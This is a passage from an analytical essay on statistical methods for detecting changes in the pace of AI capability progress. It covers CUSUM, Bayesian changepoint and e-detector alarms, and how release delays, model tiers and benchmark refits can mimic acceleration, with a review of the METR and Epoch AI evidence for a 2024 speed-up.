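After 12 results this boundary is about 10.6, compared with 6.8 for the ordinary limit of 1.96√n. If results are shifted by one standard deviation from the start and the noise cancels out, the sum passes the ordinary limit at the fourth result and this boundary at the tenth. The boundary takes six more results to cross because it allows for checking after every release, for as long as one likes.

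Later changes take longer to detect. After 20 ordinary results, the same shift takes another 20 to cross the boundary, because the boundary has widened while the sum has stayed flat. In simulations, Chu and colleagues also found that detection time depended on the size of the change. Later work tried to reduce the delay for late changes. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) explains that the standard statistic pools all results since monitoring began, including those from before the change. If a shift of three standard deviations follows 20 ordinary results, four releases later the average of all 24 is only half a standard deviation above the earlier level, while the average of the last four shows the full shift. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) found in simulations that tests based on such moving estimates compared well with the 1996 test when the change came late.

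All these methods need a training period in which the trend doesn't change. In *Monitoring Structural Change in Dynamic Econometric Models*, Hornik, Kleiber and colleagues start from a history in which the relationship is "known to be stable". That is hard to guarantee for AI. If the pace changed in 2024, a training period from 2023 to 2025 mixes two trends, and one short enough to avoid the change contains few results.

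### The probability that a new run has begun

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method for estimating the run length, which is the number of results since the last change. The method assigns a probability to each possible run length and updates all the probabilities after every result.

Before each result arrives, the analyst assumes some probability, called the hazard, that a new run is about to begin. If they expect a change once every λ results on average, regardless of how long the current run has lasted, the hazard is 1/λ. They move that share of the probability to a new run and leave the rest with the existing ones. After seeing the result, they multiply the probability of each run length by how likely the result was under that run, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. A run that predicted the result well gains probability. A new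 run has no data yet, so its predictions are vague and an ordinary result lowers its probability.

In the example with a noise of 2 points, suppose the analyst expects a change once every 18 releases, or every three years, and assumes that the distance from the old line to the new level is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 points. After a result 6 points above the old line, the probability that a new run has begun rises from 6% to 52%. The probability of a change within the last two results then drops to 13% if the next result is back on the old line, or rises to 99% if it is again 6 points above.

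The trade-off between false alarms and delay depends on the hazard and on the probability at which the analyst raises an alarm. An analyst who expects a change only once in 180 releases would put the probability of a change at 9% after the first high result and 87% after the second, so with an alarm level of 90% would have to wait for a third. The method has no guaranteed false-alarm rate if its assumptions are wrong. Adams and MacKay set λ, the expected number of measurements between changes, to 250 for 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where the rock changed many times. For a capability series that may contain only one or two changes, λ is mostly guesswork.

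Their standard setup also treats results within a run as scattered around a constant average. If an analyst applied it to deviations from the old trend, a steeper slope would show up as a series of small jumps. To detect a slope change properly, the analyst has to fit a separate line to each run, which takes more results than estimating an average.

### Alarms built from fair bets

Much recent work uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the old trend at fair odds. Repeated wins are evidence that the trend no longer holds. With normal noise, e^(z − 0.5) is an e-value, and its logarithm, z − 0.5, is what the CUSUM adds at each step.

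As results arrive, the analyst multiplies successive e-values together. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to set the alarm threshold. If nothing changes, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, however often the analyst checks.

The bets above start on one date. To detect a change at an unknown date, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) in *E-detectors* start a new series of bets at every result and combine them, for example by adding up the winnings. The total is an e-detector if, when there is no change, its average at the time the analyst stops is at most the average number of results seen by then, whatever rule the analyst uses to stop. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches b, the average run length (the average number of results before a false alarm) is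 at least b.

Shin and colleagues tried this on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no game was decided by more than 80 points, and looked for a rise in the team's average margin from −1 or worse to better than +1. With a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 games, the detector signalled an improvement in early 2015, during LeBron James's first season back with the team.

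A rule can have a long average run length and still often raise a false alarm early. For example, a rule that ignores the data and raises an alarm at the first result half the time, and at the 669th otherwise, also has an average run length of 335. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors exclude such rules, because the chance of a false alarm within the first t results is at most t/b. With b at 335, the chance in the first two years of the example, or 12 releases, is at most 3.6%. Ramdas also describes a version that counts samples instead of time. The choice matters for AI because a limit per result allows more false alarms per year as releases become more frequent.

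The guarantee makes detection slower. At the CUSUM's alarm level of 4, the guarantee is only e⁴, or about 55, results per false alarm, although the real figure with normal, independent noise is 335. Guaranteeing 335 requires raising the alarm level to ln 335, or 5.8, and a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 12 results to detect instead of 8.4. In return, the limit also holds for many kinds of non-normal noise, as long as large errors are no more common than the e-values allow for. The analyst must still have the old trend right.

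Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, deal with the case in which both the old and new patterns are unknown. Their method looks for the single unchanging pattern that best explains all the data, and gives an alarm only if even that one explains them badly. When false alarms are rare and the change comes late enough, the delay for a shift of δ standard deviations is at most about

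2 ln(b) / δ²

results. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore costs about 4.6 more results for a shift of one standard deviation, but only half a result for a shift of three. Limiting the chance of ever giving a false alarm costs more, and the extra delay grows with the logarithm of how long monitoring had run before the change. A change right at the start can't be detected at all, since the new pattern is then the only one in the data.

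### What an alarm leaves open

In the worked example, the level shift and the doubled slope both end in an alarm, so an analyst can't tell from the alarm alone which of them happened. The analyst has to fit a new line with its own level and slope. The standard error of that slope is the noise divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the release dates from their average. With noise of 2 points and three releases two months apart, that is 2/√(2/36), or about 8.5 points a year. It falls to 5.4 with four releases and 2.9 with six.

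If the slope has doubled, the extra slope is 14 points a year. After three releases, the 95% interval around it would run from −3 to 31, which includes both an unchanged slope and a tripled one. With four releases it would run from about 3 to 25, and with six from 8 to 20.

The releases that set off the alarm tend to exaggerate the change, so reusing them would repeat the error of testing a bend picked out by eye. It is safer to estimate the new slope only from models released after the alarm. Five such models would give a standard error of 3.8 points a year and a 96% chance of detecting a doubled slope at the 5% level. For a doubled slope, the alarm comes at the third release after the change, so the test finishes at the eighth, 16 months after the change. For a slope that rose by half, the alarm comes at the fifth release and the test needs about seven more, or two years in total.

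### The data as they stood

Monitoring also assumes that past results don't change, but official statistics are often revised. This mattered for US productivity in the 1990s, when noise also made a change in growth hard to detect. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, by Kahn and Rich, reports that output per hour outside farming grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% until 1995 and by about 3% again from 1996. Annualised quarterly growth had a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, which is much larger than the change. In the table from SAS, a CUSUM tuned to a shift of half a standard deviation, with an alarm level of 6, needs about 21 quarters to detect a shift of that size, and the productivity shift was smaller.

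Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, detected faster growth sooner by using data on pay and consumption as well as productivity and hours worked. In standard growth theory, output per hour, pay per hour and consumption relative to hours worked all share one long-run trend. Kahn and Rich modelled that trend as switching between fast and slow growth, and estimated the probability of fast growth in each quarter. With data to the end of 1998, the probability was 0.69. It passed 0.9 with data to the first quarter of 1999, and 0.95 with data to the end of that year. Later data raised the estimate for late 1998 itself above 0.95, about a year before they could have reached that confidence in real time. With only productivity and hours worked, the model still gave a probability of around 0.5 in 2002.

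The extra series also brought more false alarms. The real-time probability of fast growth reached 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992, but estimates using later data put all three at 0.10 or less. An alarm threshold of 0.5 would have misled an analyst three times, while a threshold of 0.9 would have avoided those errors and still caught the real change in early 1999.

But this wasn't quite a real-time test, as Kahn and Rich acknowledge. They cut off the series at each date but used figures that statisticians had since revised many times, and they estimated the model's parameters from the full record. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, published in November 2006, instead uses the figures as they stood each August from 1993. The August 1997 data showed no change. The probability of fast growth rose distinctly with the 1998 data, and with the 1999 data it almost matched the later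 estimate. Kahn and Rich now date the acceleration to about 1997, so their method could have given a first sign within a year and a conclusive one within two. It was only during the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing fairly strongly, that most economists accepted the gains would last.

For about a year from the middle of 2005, Kahn and Rich's model warned of a return to slow growth because pay appeared to be growing slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upward, and the probability of slow growth fell below 0.05. An analyst who ran the model only on the revised data would not have seen the false alarm. There was no usable vintage of the data for 1996, because a change in indexation methods had temporarily broken the link between old and new figures.

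Old ECI scores can also change. Testing whether a rule would have detected a change in April 2026, for example, requires the scores as they were published that month, both for fitting the baseline and for applying the rule.

### What to write down beforehand

The false-alarm rates above hold only if the analyst fixes the rule before seeing the results, for the same reason that a change date picked from the data needs a higher threshold. A usable plan for the worked example would settle these points:

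- The measure, including its scale and version, and whether the analyst will recompute old scores after a revision or keep them as first published. If other measures count as well, the plan should say whether one alarm is enough or several have to agree.
- The baseline period, with a start and end date, and the trend fitted to it. The plan should also state the trend's standard error, because with only 12 baseline releases that error alone can set off the alarm within a couple of years.
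- Which models count. Counting every release, only each developer's best model or only frontier records gives different noise and a different number of results per year. The plan also has to cover previews and models that a developer has tested but not released.
- The noise model, meaning the standard deviation, how much of one error carries over to the next, and any cap on a single result. An analyst who adds the cap only after a surprising model comes out is choosing whether to have an alarm.
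- The alarm level, with the resulting false-alarm rate and the expected delay for the smallest change worth catching. Simulation with the chosen noise model gives better figures than the standard tables.
- The follow-up test for persistence. In the example, the analyst could wait for five releases after the alarm, fit a line with a free level, and report a lasting change of pace only if the 95% interval for the extra slope lies above zero. If it doesn't, they report a rise above the old trend whose shape they can't yet tell, and say how many more releases they will wait for.

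## How release schedules and changing benchmarks imitate acceleration

A chart of AI progress can bend because developers changed when they release models or because testers changed what they measure, even if the pace of progress stayed the same. These changes push many results in the same direction, so they don't average out as results accumulate, as random noise does. Stricter significance thresholds guard against that noise, but a bend caused by these changes can still pass them.

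### Delays between training and release

Charts usually place a model at its release date, although most of its abilities were settled when training ended. Suppose a developer finishes one model in month 10 and releases it in month 16, then finishes the next in month 17 and releases it in month 18. The chart fits seven months of steady progress into two, so progress looks 3.5 times as fast as it was. If the true pace is 14 points a year on the ECI, the chart shows 49 points a year.

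If the developer keeps releasing models one month after training, later models improve at the old rate and the chart shows a level shift worth five months of progress. If the delay goes back to six months, the quick release turns out to be a spike. A delay that shrinks gradually looks more like a slope change. If it falls from six months to one while the developer makes 15 months of progress, the developer releases that progress over ten months, and the pace seems 1.5 times as fast throughout.

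However, a release delay can't fall below zero. A developer that used to wait six months to release a model can gain at most six months of false progress by releasing sooner, or 7 points if scores rise 14 points a year. A real doubling of the pace adds an extra 7 points in its first six months and keeps adding more, so shorter delays alone are unlikely to explain a bend in the trend that lasts for years.

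Dating models by the end of training removes this distortion. Developers often don't publish that date, so the analyst may have to repeat the analysis with the earliest and latest plausible dates for each model. The analyst also has to decide which stage of training counts, since pretraining can end months before reinforcement learning does. The dispute in late 2026 over OpenAI's pretraining gains is partly about such delays.

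### Held-back models and bundled improvements

Developers do not release some of the models they finish. Suppose a developer finishes models in months 0, 4, 8 and 12, but releases only the first and the last, each as soon as it is ready. Its best public score stays flat for a year and then rises by 14 points. If a rival releases a model in month 11 that scores 1 point above the first, the best public score from any developer rises by 13 points in the next month, although nobody has sped up. If the developer later publishes scores for the models it held back, the analyst can add them to the record at the dates when each model finished training.

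Analysts also need a consistent rule for dating models that a developer has announced but not released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it publicly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimated that the model represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI. This is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public one. Todd added that the gap would be three months if a full release took another month. Dating the model by its release instead of its announcement would then reduce the apparent speed-up from threefold to twofold.

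A developer can also hold back improvements for one large release. Suppose three projects finish in months 2, 4 and 6, and each adds 2.3 points. If the developer releases each one as it finishes, scores rise steadily at about 14 points a year. If it instead leaves all three out of a minor update in month 5 and includes them in a major model in month 6, scores rise about 7 points in one month, six times that pace. Measuring from one major release to the next gives the right rate, because it includes the whole period of development.

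### Clustered launches

Launches by different developers can also bunch. Suppose three equally capable developers each release a model every six months. If their launches are two months apart, the record rises by 2.3 points each time. If all three launch in the same month, the record stays flat for most of the half-year and then jumps by 7 points. An analyst who starts measuring in the quiet period and stops just after the launches will see an apparent acceleration. To avoid this, they can measure over at least one full release cycle.

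An annual rate calculated from two models released close together can be absurd. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for a given performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

A useful check is to refit the trend with one release left out at a time. Suppose five models come out two months apart after a suspected change. The first four are exactly on the old line of 14 points a year, and the last is 6 points above it. A line fitted to all five rises at 21 points a year, 1.5 times the old pace, but without the last model it rises at 14. If the pace had really increased to 21 points a year, leaving out any one model would make little difference.

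When several models are released close together, the analyst has to drop all of them. If three developers each launch a model 6 points above the trend line in the final month, the fitted slope is 24 points a year, and dropping one of the three only lowers it to 23. A real change will also fail this check at first, because only one or two models show it. A failure at that stage means it is too early to tell whether the pace has changed.

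### A larger model tier

Developers often sell models in several sizes, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Suppose each size scores 6 points higher than the one below, and every size gains 14 points a year. When the developer adds a larger size at the top, the highest score jumps by 6 points and then keeps rising by 14 points a year. Tracking a single size over time avoids mistaking that jump for a faster pace.

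According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier above Opus. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's comparison of it with Opus 4.7, which the company announced nine days after Mythos Preview. On the AECI, a line through Anthropic's frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead. An analyst who followed only the Opus tier would have seen almost no change from the trend.

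Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much, which suggests it is about five times as large. In that case, Anthropic may have brought future gains forward with an increase in training compute that it can't keep repeating. But tiers aren't perfectly comparable either. A developer can change the size of a tier between versions, or train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which passes on some of the larger model's gains. And for someone who wants to know what AI can do now, the most capable model matters more than any one tier.

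A chart of a single developer can also mislead, because the developer may just be catching up with its rivals. If the frontier gains 14 points in a year, a company that starts 6 points behind and draws level gains 20. Todd considers this a possible explanation for Anthropic's rise, since its models had been behind on the ECI. Plotting the developer next to the overall frontier shows whether this is happening.

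### Charts that keep only the records

A chart of frontier records leaves out Opus 4.7 because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. The chart therefore shows the model that was far above the old trend line but not the one that was close to it.

The record also depends on how many models developers release. If the scores of models released at the same time scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three is on average 1.7 points above the trend, and the best of 12 is 3.3 points above. Going from three releases to 12 in the same period therefore raises the record by 1.6 points on average, even if the typical model is no better.

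Record-only data also omit quiet periods. Suppose the record rises from 130 to 137 in six months, and then no model beats it for another six. A line through the two records shows a gain of 14 points a year, although the average over the whole year is 7. Analysts can keep the quiet periods in the data by carrying each record forward day by day. They can also include major releases that set no record. Epoch AI compared both approaches with record-only data in its April 2026 analysis.

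Even then, some models may have no score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the group publishes its estimates, warns readers not to treat them as a complete record of the most capable models. Its list of recent models without an estimate included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations it uses to assess risks from autonomous AI. If unusually strong models are more likely to be tested, the chart will be biased upward.

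### Saturated tests and their replacements

Benchmarks differ in how quickly scores rise with capability. According to Epoch AI, going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. At a steady 14 points a year, that rise would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. An analyst who switched from WeirdML to ARC-AGI would see scores rise more than two and a half times as fast.

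Such switches are common because models eventually score close to the maximum on older tests. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the score rose only from 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 a year later. Scores can't go much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. On a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. A chart that switched from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 would show annual gains rising from about 1.5 percentage points to more than 25.

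Placing all the tests on one scale, as the ECI does, removes most of this effect. However, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most scores are on the flat bottom of the S-curve. Suppose a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI has a true difficulty of 160, but the fit puts it at 170. A model with a capability of 155 would score 26%, which the fit would convert to a capability of 165. The model's results on other benchmarks would bring the estimate back down, but new models often have few results.

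### Refitting and changing the task set

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. The pace since 2023 was therefore 1.2 times the pace over the whole period with the old suite and 1.5 times with the new one.

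An analyst who mixes results from two versions of a test suite can find an increase that neither version supports. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on METR's old suite, and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes on the new suite, an apparent 2.3-fold increase. When both models are measured on the same suite, the increase is 1.5-fold on the old one and 1.8-fold on the new one. METR considers the new suite an improvement, so the 1.8-fold figure may be closer to the truth.

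Refitting an index can also make progress appear to accelerate. When Epoch AI refits the ECI, it rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose new benchmark results reduce the estimated gap between these two models by 10% but leave the gap between GPT-5 and a later model unchanged. Epoch AI would then stretch the scale to keep the first gap at 20 points, which would move a later model at 160 to about 161. Progress after GPT-5 would look 11% faster than it did before the refit, while progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would look the same.

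To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some of them and refitted the scores 100 times. The median pace was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, close to the 0.55 they got with the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The average pace therefore looks fairly reliable, but dropping benchmarks at random doesn't test for an error that all the newer ones share, and such an error could cause a bend in the trend.

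Holding the benchmark set fixed prevents these changes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a related method, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and steepness fixed and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. An analyst who does this for a whole series should first wait until enough models have scored in the middle of each benchmark's range, or errors in the early estimates of difficulty and steepness will carry through the series. A fixed set eventually saturates, and the analyst can then run the old and new sets on the same models, as METR did, and report the trend on each.

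### Training aimed at the tests

Developers can raise scores by training models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. This makes a trend steeper only if the effect grows. A constant advantage of 3 points raises every score equally, while an advantage that grows from zero to 3 points over a year adds 3 points to that year's gain.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that time horizons were vulnerable to this in 2025. The best models then had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train towards them, even by accident. More generally, METR has noted that any task a program can grade can also be used to train models with reinforcement learning.

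Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that major developers had publicly reported with benchmarks they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits often gave differences nearly as large. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the comparison uses average levels, so it can't show whether the advantage grew over time.

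In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The benchmark's scores therefore overstate how useful the models are, but they overstate the pace of improvement only if the rejected share has been rising.

Private tests are harder to train for, so a trend that looks the same on them is more credible. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) re-estimates models' time horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on this type of task in general.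 METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate for a model near the limit of what the suite can measure.

### Wide errors at a test's ceiling

METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can't show clearly where the strongest models start to fail. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of around 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

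The shape of the fitted curve matters too. METR models the chance of success as

success(t) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force the fit to choose a shallower slope. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and there are no very long tasks to correct it. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better.

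Errors in task length have a similar effect. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In noisy data, the tasks that appear longest are mostly overestimates. By METR's rough calculation, correcting for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% but barely change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of 131 days, the correction would remove two to three months of apparent progress, nearly all of it from the end of the chart, where people look for an acceleration.

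For Mythos Preview, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, from two months earlier, were exact. A horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview would then mean a doubling time of nearly five months, 55 hours would mean a doubling time of four weeks, and 8.5 hours would mean the newer model was worse than the older one. The estimate is therefore compatible with both no acceleration and a very large one.

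Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions, points out that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which seems to have been notably less capable than the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. Plotting the early version's result at the launch date makes progress look slower than it was.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Until such tasks exist, analysts can treat results near the ceiling as lower bounds instead of exact values, and check whether a bend remains when they fit several reasonable curves.

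### When two measures bend together

The ECI and the time horizon both steepened in 2024, but the two measures may share a fault, which would weaken the agreement that many people take as evidence that progress really sped up. Both turn success rates into capability with an S-shaped curve, and on both, the tasks that separated the best models changed at around the same time. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list came out in 2024 or 2025, and many of them test coding, mathematics or computer use. In METR's suite, as models improved, the tasks that separated the best ones shifted from small software actions that take people seconds to projects with many steps. Reasoning models are especially good at such tasks.

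This could bend the time horizon trend. Suppose each doubling of task length takes six months of progress for tasks under ten minutes, but only four months for longer ones, because length adds less difficulty there. When the best models pass ten minutes, the doubling time falls from six months to four even though the pace of progress hasn't changed. The ECI could bend for a related reason. It assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and steepness, not in basic shape, so if the newer benchmarks have a different shape, some of the error ends up in the models' scores. Ho and colleagues got an equally good fit with straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%, but they again used one shape for every benchmark.

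Still, agreement between measures is some evidence of a real change. Suppose a measure's trend has an 80% chance of bending upward if progress really speeds up and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If two independent measures both bend, the evidence favours a real change by 16 to 1. Adding a 10% chance of a shared fault that bends both, whether or not progress speeds up, lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1. With the same chance of a fault, one measure alone would give only 2.9 to 1. The ECI and METR's time horizon differ in important ways. METR uses its own tasks and human completion times, while the ECI uses published benchmarks and no human times. A shared fault would have to affect both at about the same date and by a similar amount.

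Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which fits either explanation. Progress there may have stayed steady because the test set didn't change, or because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest bend. A better test would be to refit the ECI using only benchmarks that came out before the models they score. If the 2024 bend remained, newer tests could not have caused it. But many older benchmarks were already close to saturation by then, so few can still separate the best models.

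## 2025 to April 2026: the finding that progress sped up in 2024

The evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024 came in four steps. In March 2025, METR noticed a possible change, and in December 2025, Epoch AI estimated when it had happened. In January 2026, METR published a steeper revised series, and in April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight possible trends.

### The first hint

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested 13 frontier models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, but that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". In METR's post announcing the paper, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), fitting a line only to models from 2024 and 2025 brought forward by about two and a half years the forecast date at which AI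 could complete month-long tasks half the time.

The rest of the evidence in the paper was weaker. When Kwa and colleagues left out the shortest tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) later updated *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to include o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In the new version, they put the 2023–2025 rate about 20% above the long-run rate. The horizon doubled every 207 days over the whole period, but every 143 days among the models of 2024. If the long-run trend had continued, a model would have had only a 0.6% chance of landing as far from it as o3 did. However, an analyst who ran that test on each of the 12 frontier models in the new version would have about a 7% chance of finding at least one such result by luck. A single high result could also be a spike. Kwa and colleagues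 had low confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven frontier models.

### Epoch AI estimates a date

In December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a change in the ECI's rate of growth. It extended the index back to December 2021 and kept only the models that set a new record, 17 of 149. It then fitted two connected lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they met and choosing the one with the smallest squared errors. The best date was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after, a slope ratio of 1.85. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

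These estimates were imprecise. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

The bend had a better BIC than a single line, but BIC is a lenient test on short series. Epoch AI's figures imply an F statistic of about 10. If nothing had changed, testing one date fixed in advance would give a value that high only about 0.7% of the time. Allowing for the search over dates raises this to roughly 4%, assuming independent noise of equal size, so the bend narrowly passes a 5% test.

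The old rate is the weakest part of the estimate, because only six records came before the bend. The first four, from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, rose 14.6 points in just over three months. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose only 0.8 points. The old rate of 8.3 points a year averages a burst and a long pause, neither of which looked much like steady growth at that rate.

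Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5, for example, ran from 104 to 122. Epoch reported that leaving out the pre-2023 models did not substantially change its conclusions. But without them, the estimated rate of progress before the 2024 speedup would depend mainly on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Epoch AI also compared the bend only with a single straight line. It left the comparison with a smoothly steepening curve for later, so the December analysis could not show whether the pace had changed once or was still rising.

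### METR's revised series

METR's January 2026 revision, which enlarged the task suite, made the recent trend look steeper. METR's estimate of the trend since 2023 changed, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days on the old suite to 89 on the new one. Doubling every 89 days is 2.2 times as fast as the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days.

In March 2025, METR named 2024 as a possible turning point, so models released after that month provide a fairer test than the models whose results suggested that date. On the new suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 113 days. If we treat the 60-minute figure as exact, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 gives doubling times from 76 to 182 days. Even the slowest of these is a little faster than the long-run rate.

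That result depends heavily on one release. On METR's old suite, the horizon had reached 173 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, which implied a doubling time of 165 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes, and the doubling time fell to 115 days. METR wrote in January that the growth it had measured over 2025 was "consistent with historical trends".

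Staff at METR were unsure too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasts made in early 2026, when it was still unclear whether the doubling time had shortened. About a month later, the researcher considered those forecasts much too conservative.

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted its success curves. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. Even if it had lowered the horizon at the end of the series by the full 20% and left the one at the start unchanged, the doubling time since 2024 would have risen only from 89 days to about 93. A larger problem was that the new suite was already nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

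Nguyen and Fithian's later study, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to see whether the tasks themselves could have caused the bend. It estimated from the results how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, rather than assuming a steady rise with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability could carry a model across that whole range. The best models crossed it in 2024. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and o1, released in December 2024, reached about 39.

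The flat range could have bent the trend without any change in the pace of progress, but it doesn't explain away the 2024 bend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities, rescaled to match METR's chart, the points almost coincided with METR's own. They think this is because each ability estimate depends on a model's results on every task, and difficulty rises fairly steadily with log time outside the flat range. METR's method therefore largely tracked ability, although its figures in minutes are less reliable inside that range.

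### How long it took to detect the change

The delay depends on which of Epoch AI's two change dates is right:

| Evidence | Months after April 2024 | Months after October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first hint, March 2025 | 11 | 5 |
| Epoch AI's change date, December 2025 | 20 | 14 |
| METR's revised series, January 2026 | 21 | 15 |
| Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, April 2026 | 24 | 18 |

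The change could also have come at either end of Epoch AI's interval for the ECI, which would put it 16 or 33 months before the December analysis.

Some of this delay came from a lack of measures rather than from noise. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and Ho and colleagues published the method behind the ECI the same year, so nobody could have run either analysis in 2024. Even with the ECI, an analyst in the summer of 2024 would have had only five frontier records since GPT-4, four of them from the previous few months.

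Cutting off Epoch AI's December 2025 scores at earlier dates gives a rough idea of how soon its method could have detected the acceleration. With data to the end of 2024, a single line has the better BIC. A line with an upward bend first has the better BIC in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, but only slightly. After allowing for the search over dates, the bend becomes significant at the 5% level only with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, 19 months after the estimated change. The earlier worked example, with a doubled slope and a release every two months, needed 16 months for a firm result. Once the measures existed, Epoch AI found the acceleration about as soon as the data allowed.

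### Eight curves and four measures

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI asked which kind of curve best predicts results that weren't used to fit it, instead of whether a bend improves the fit to past data. A bend that only reflects noise makes those predictions worse.

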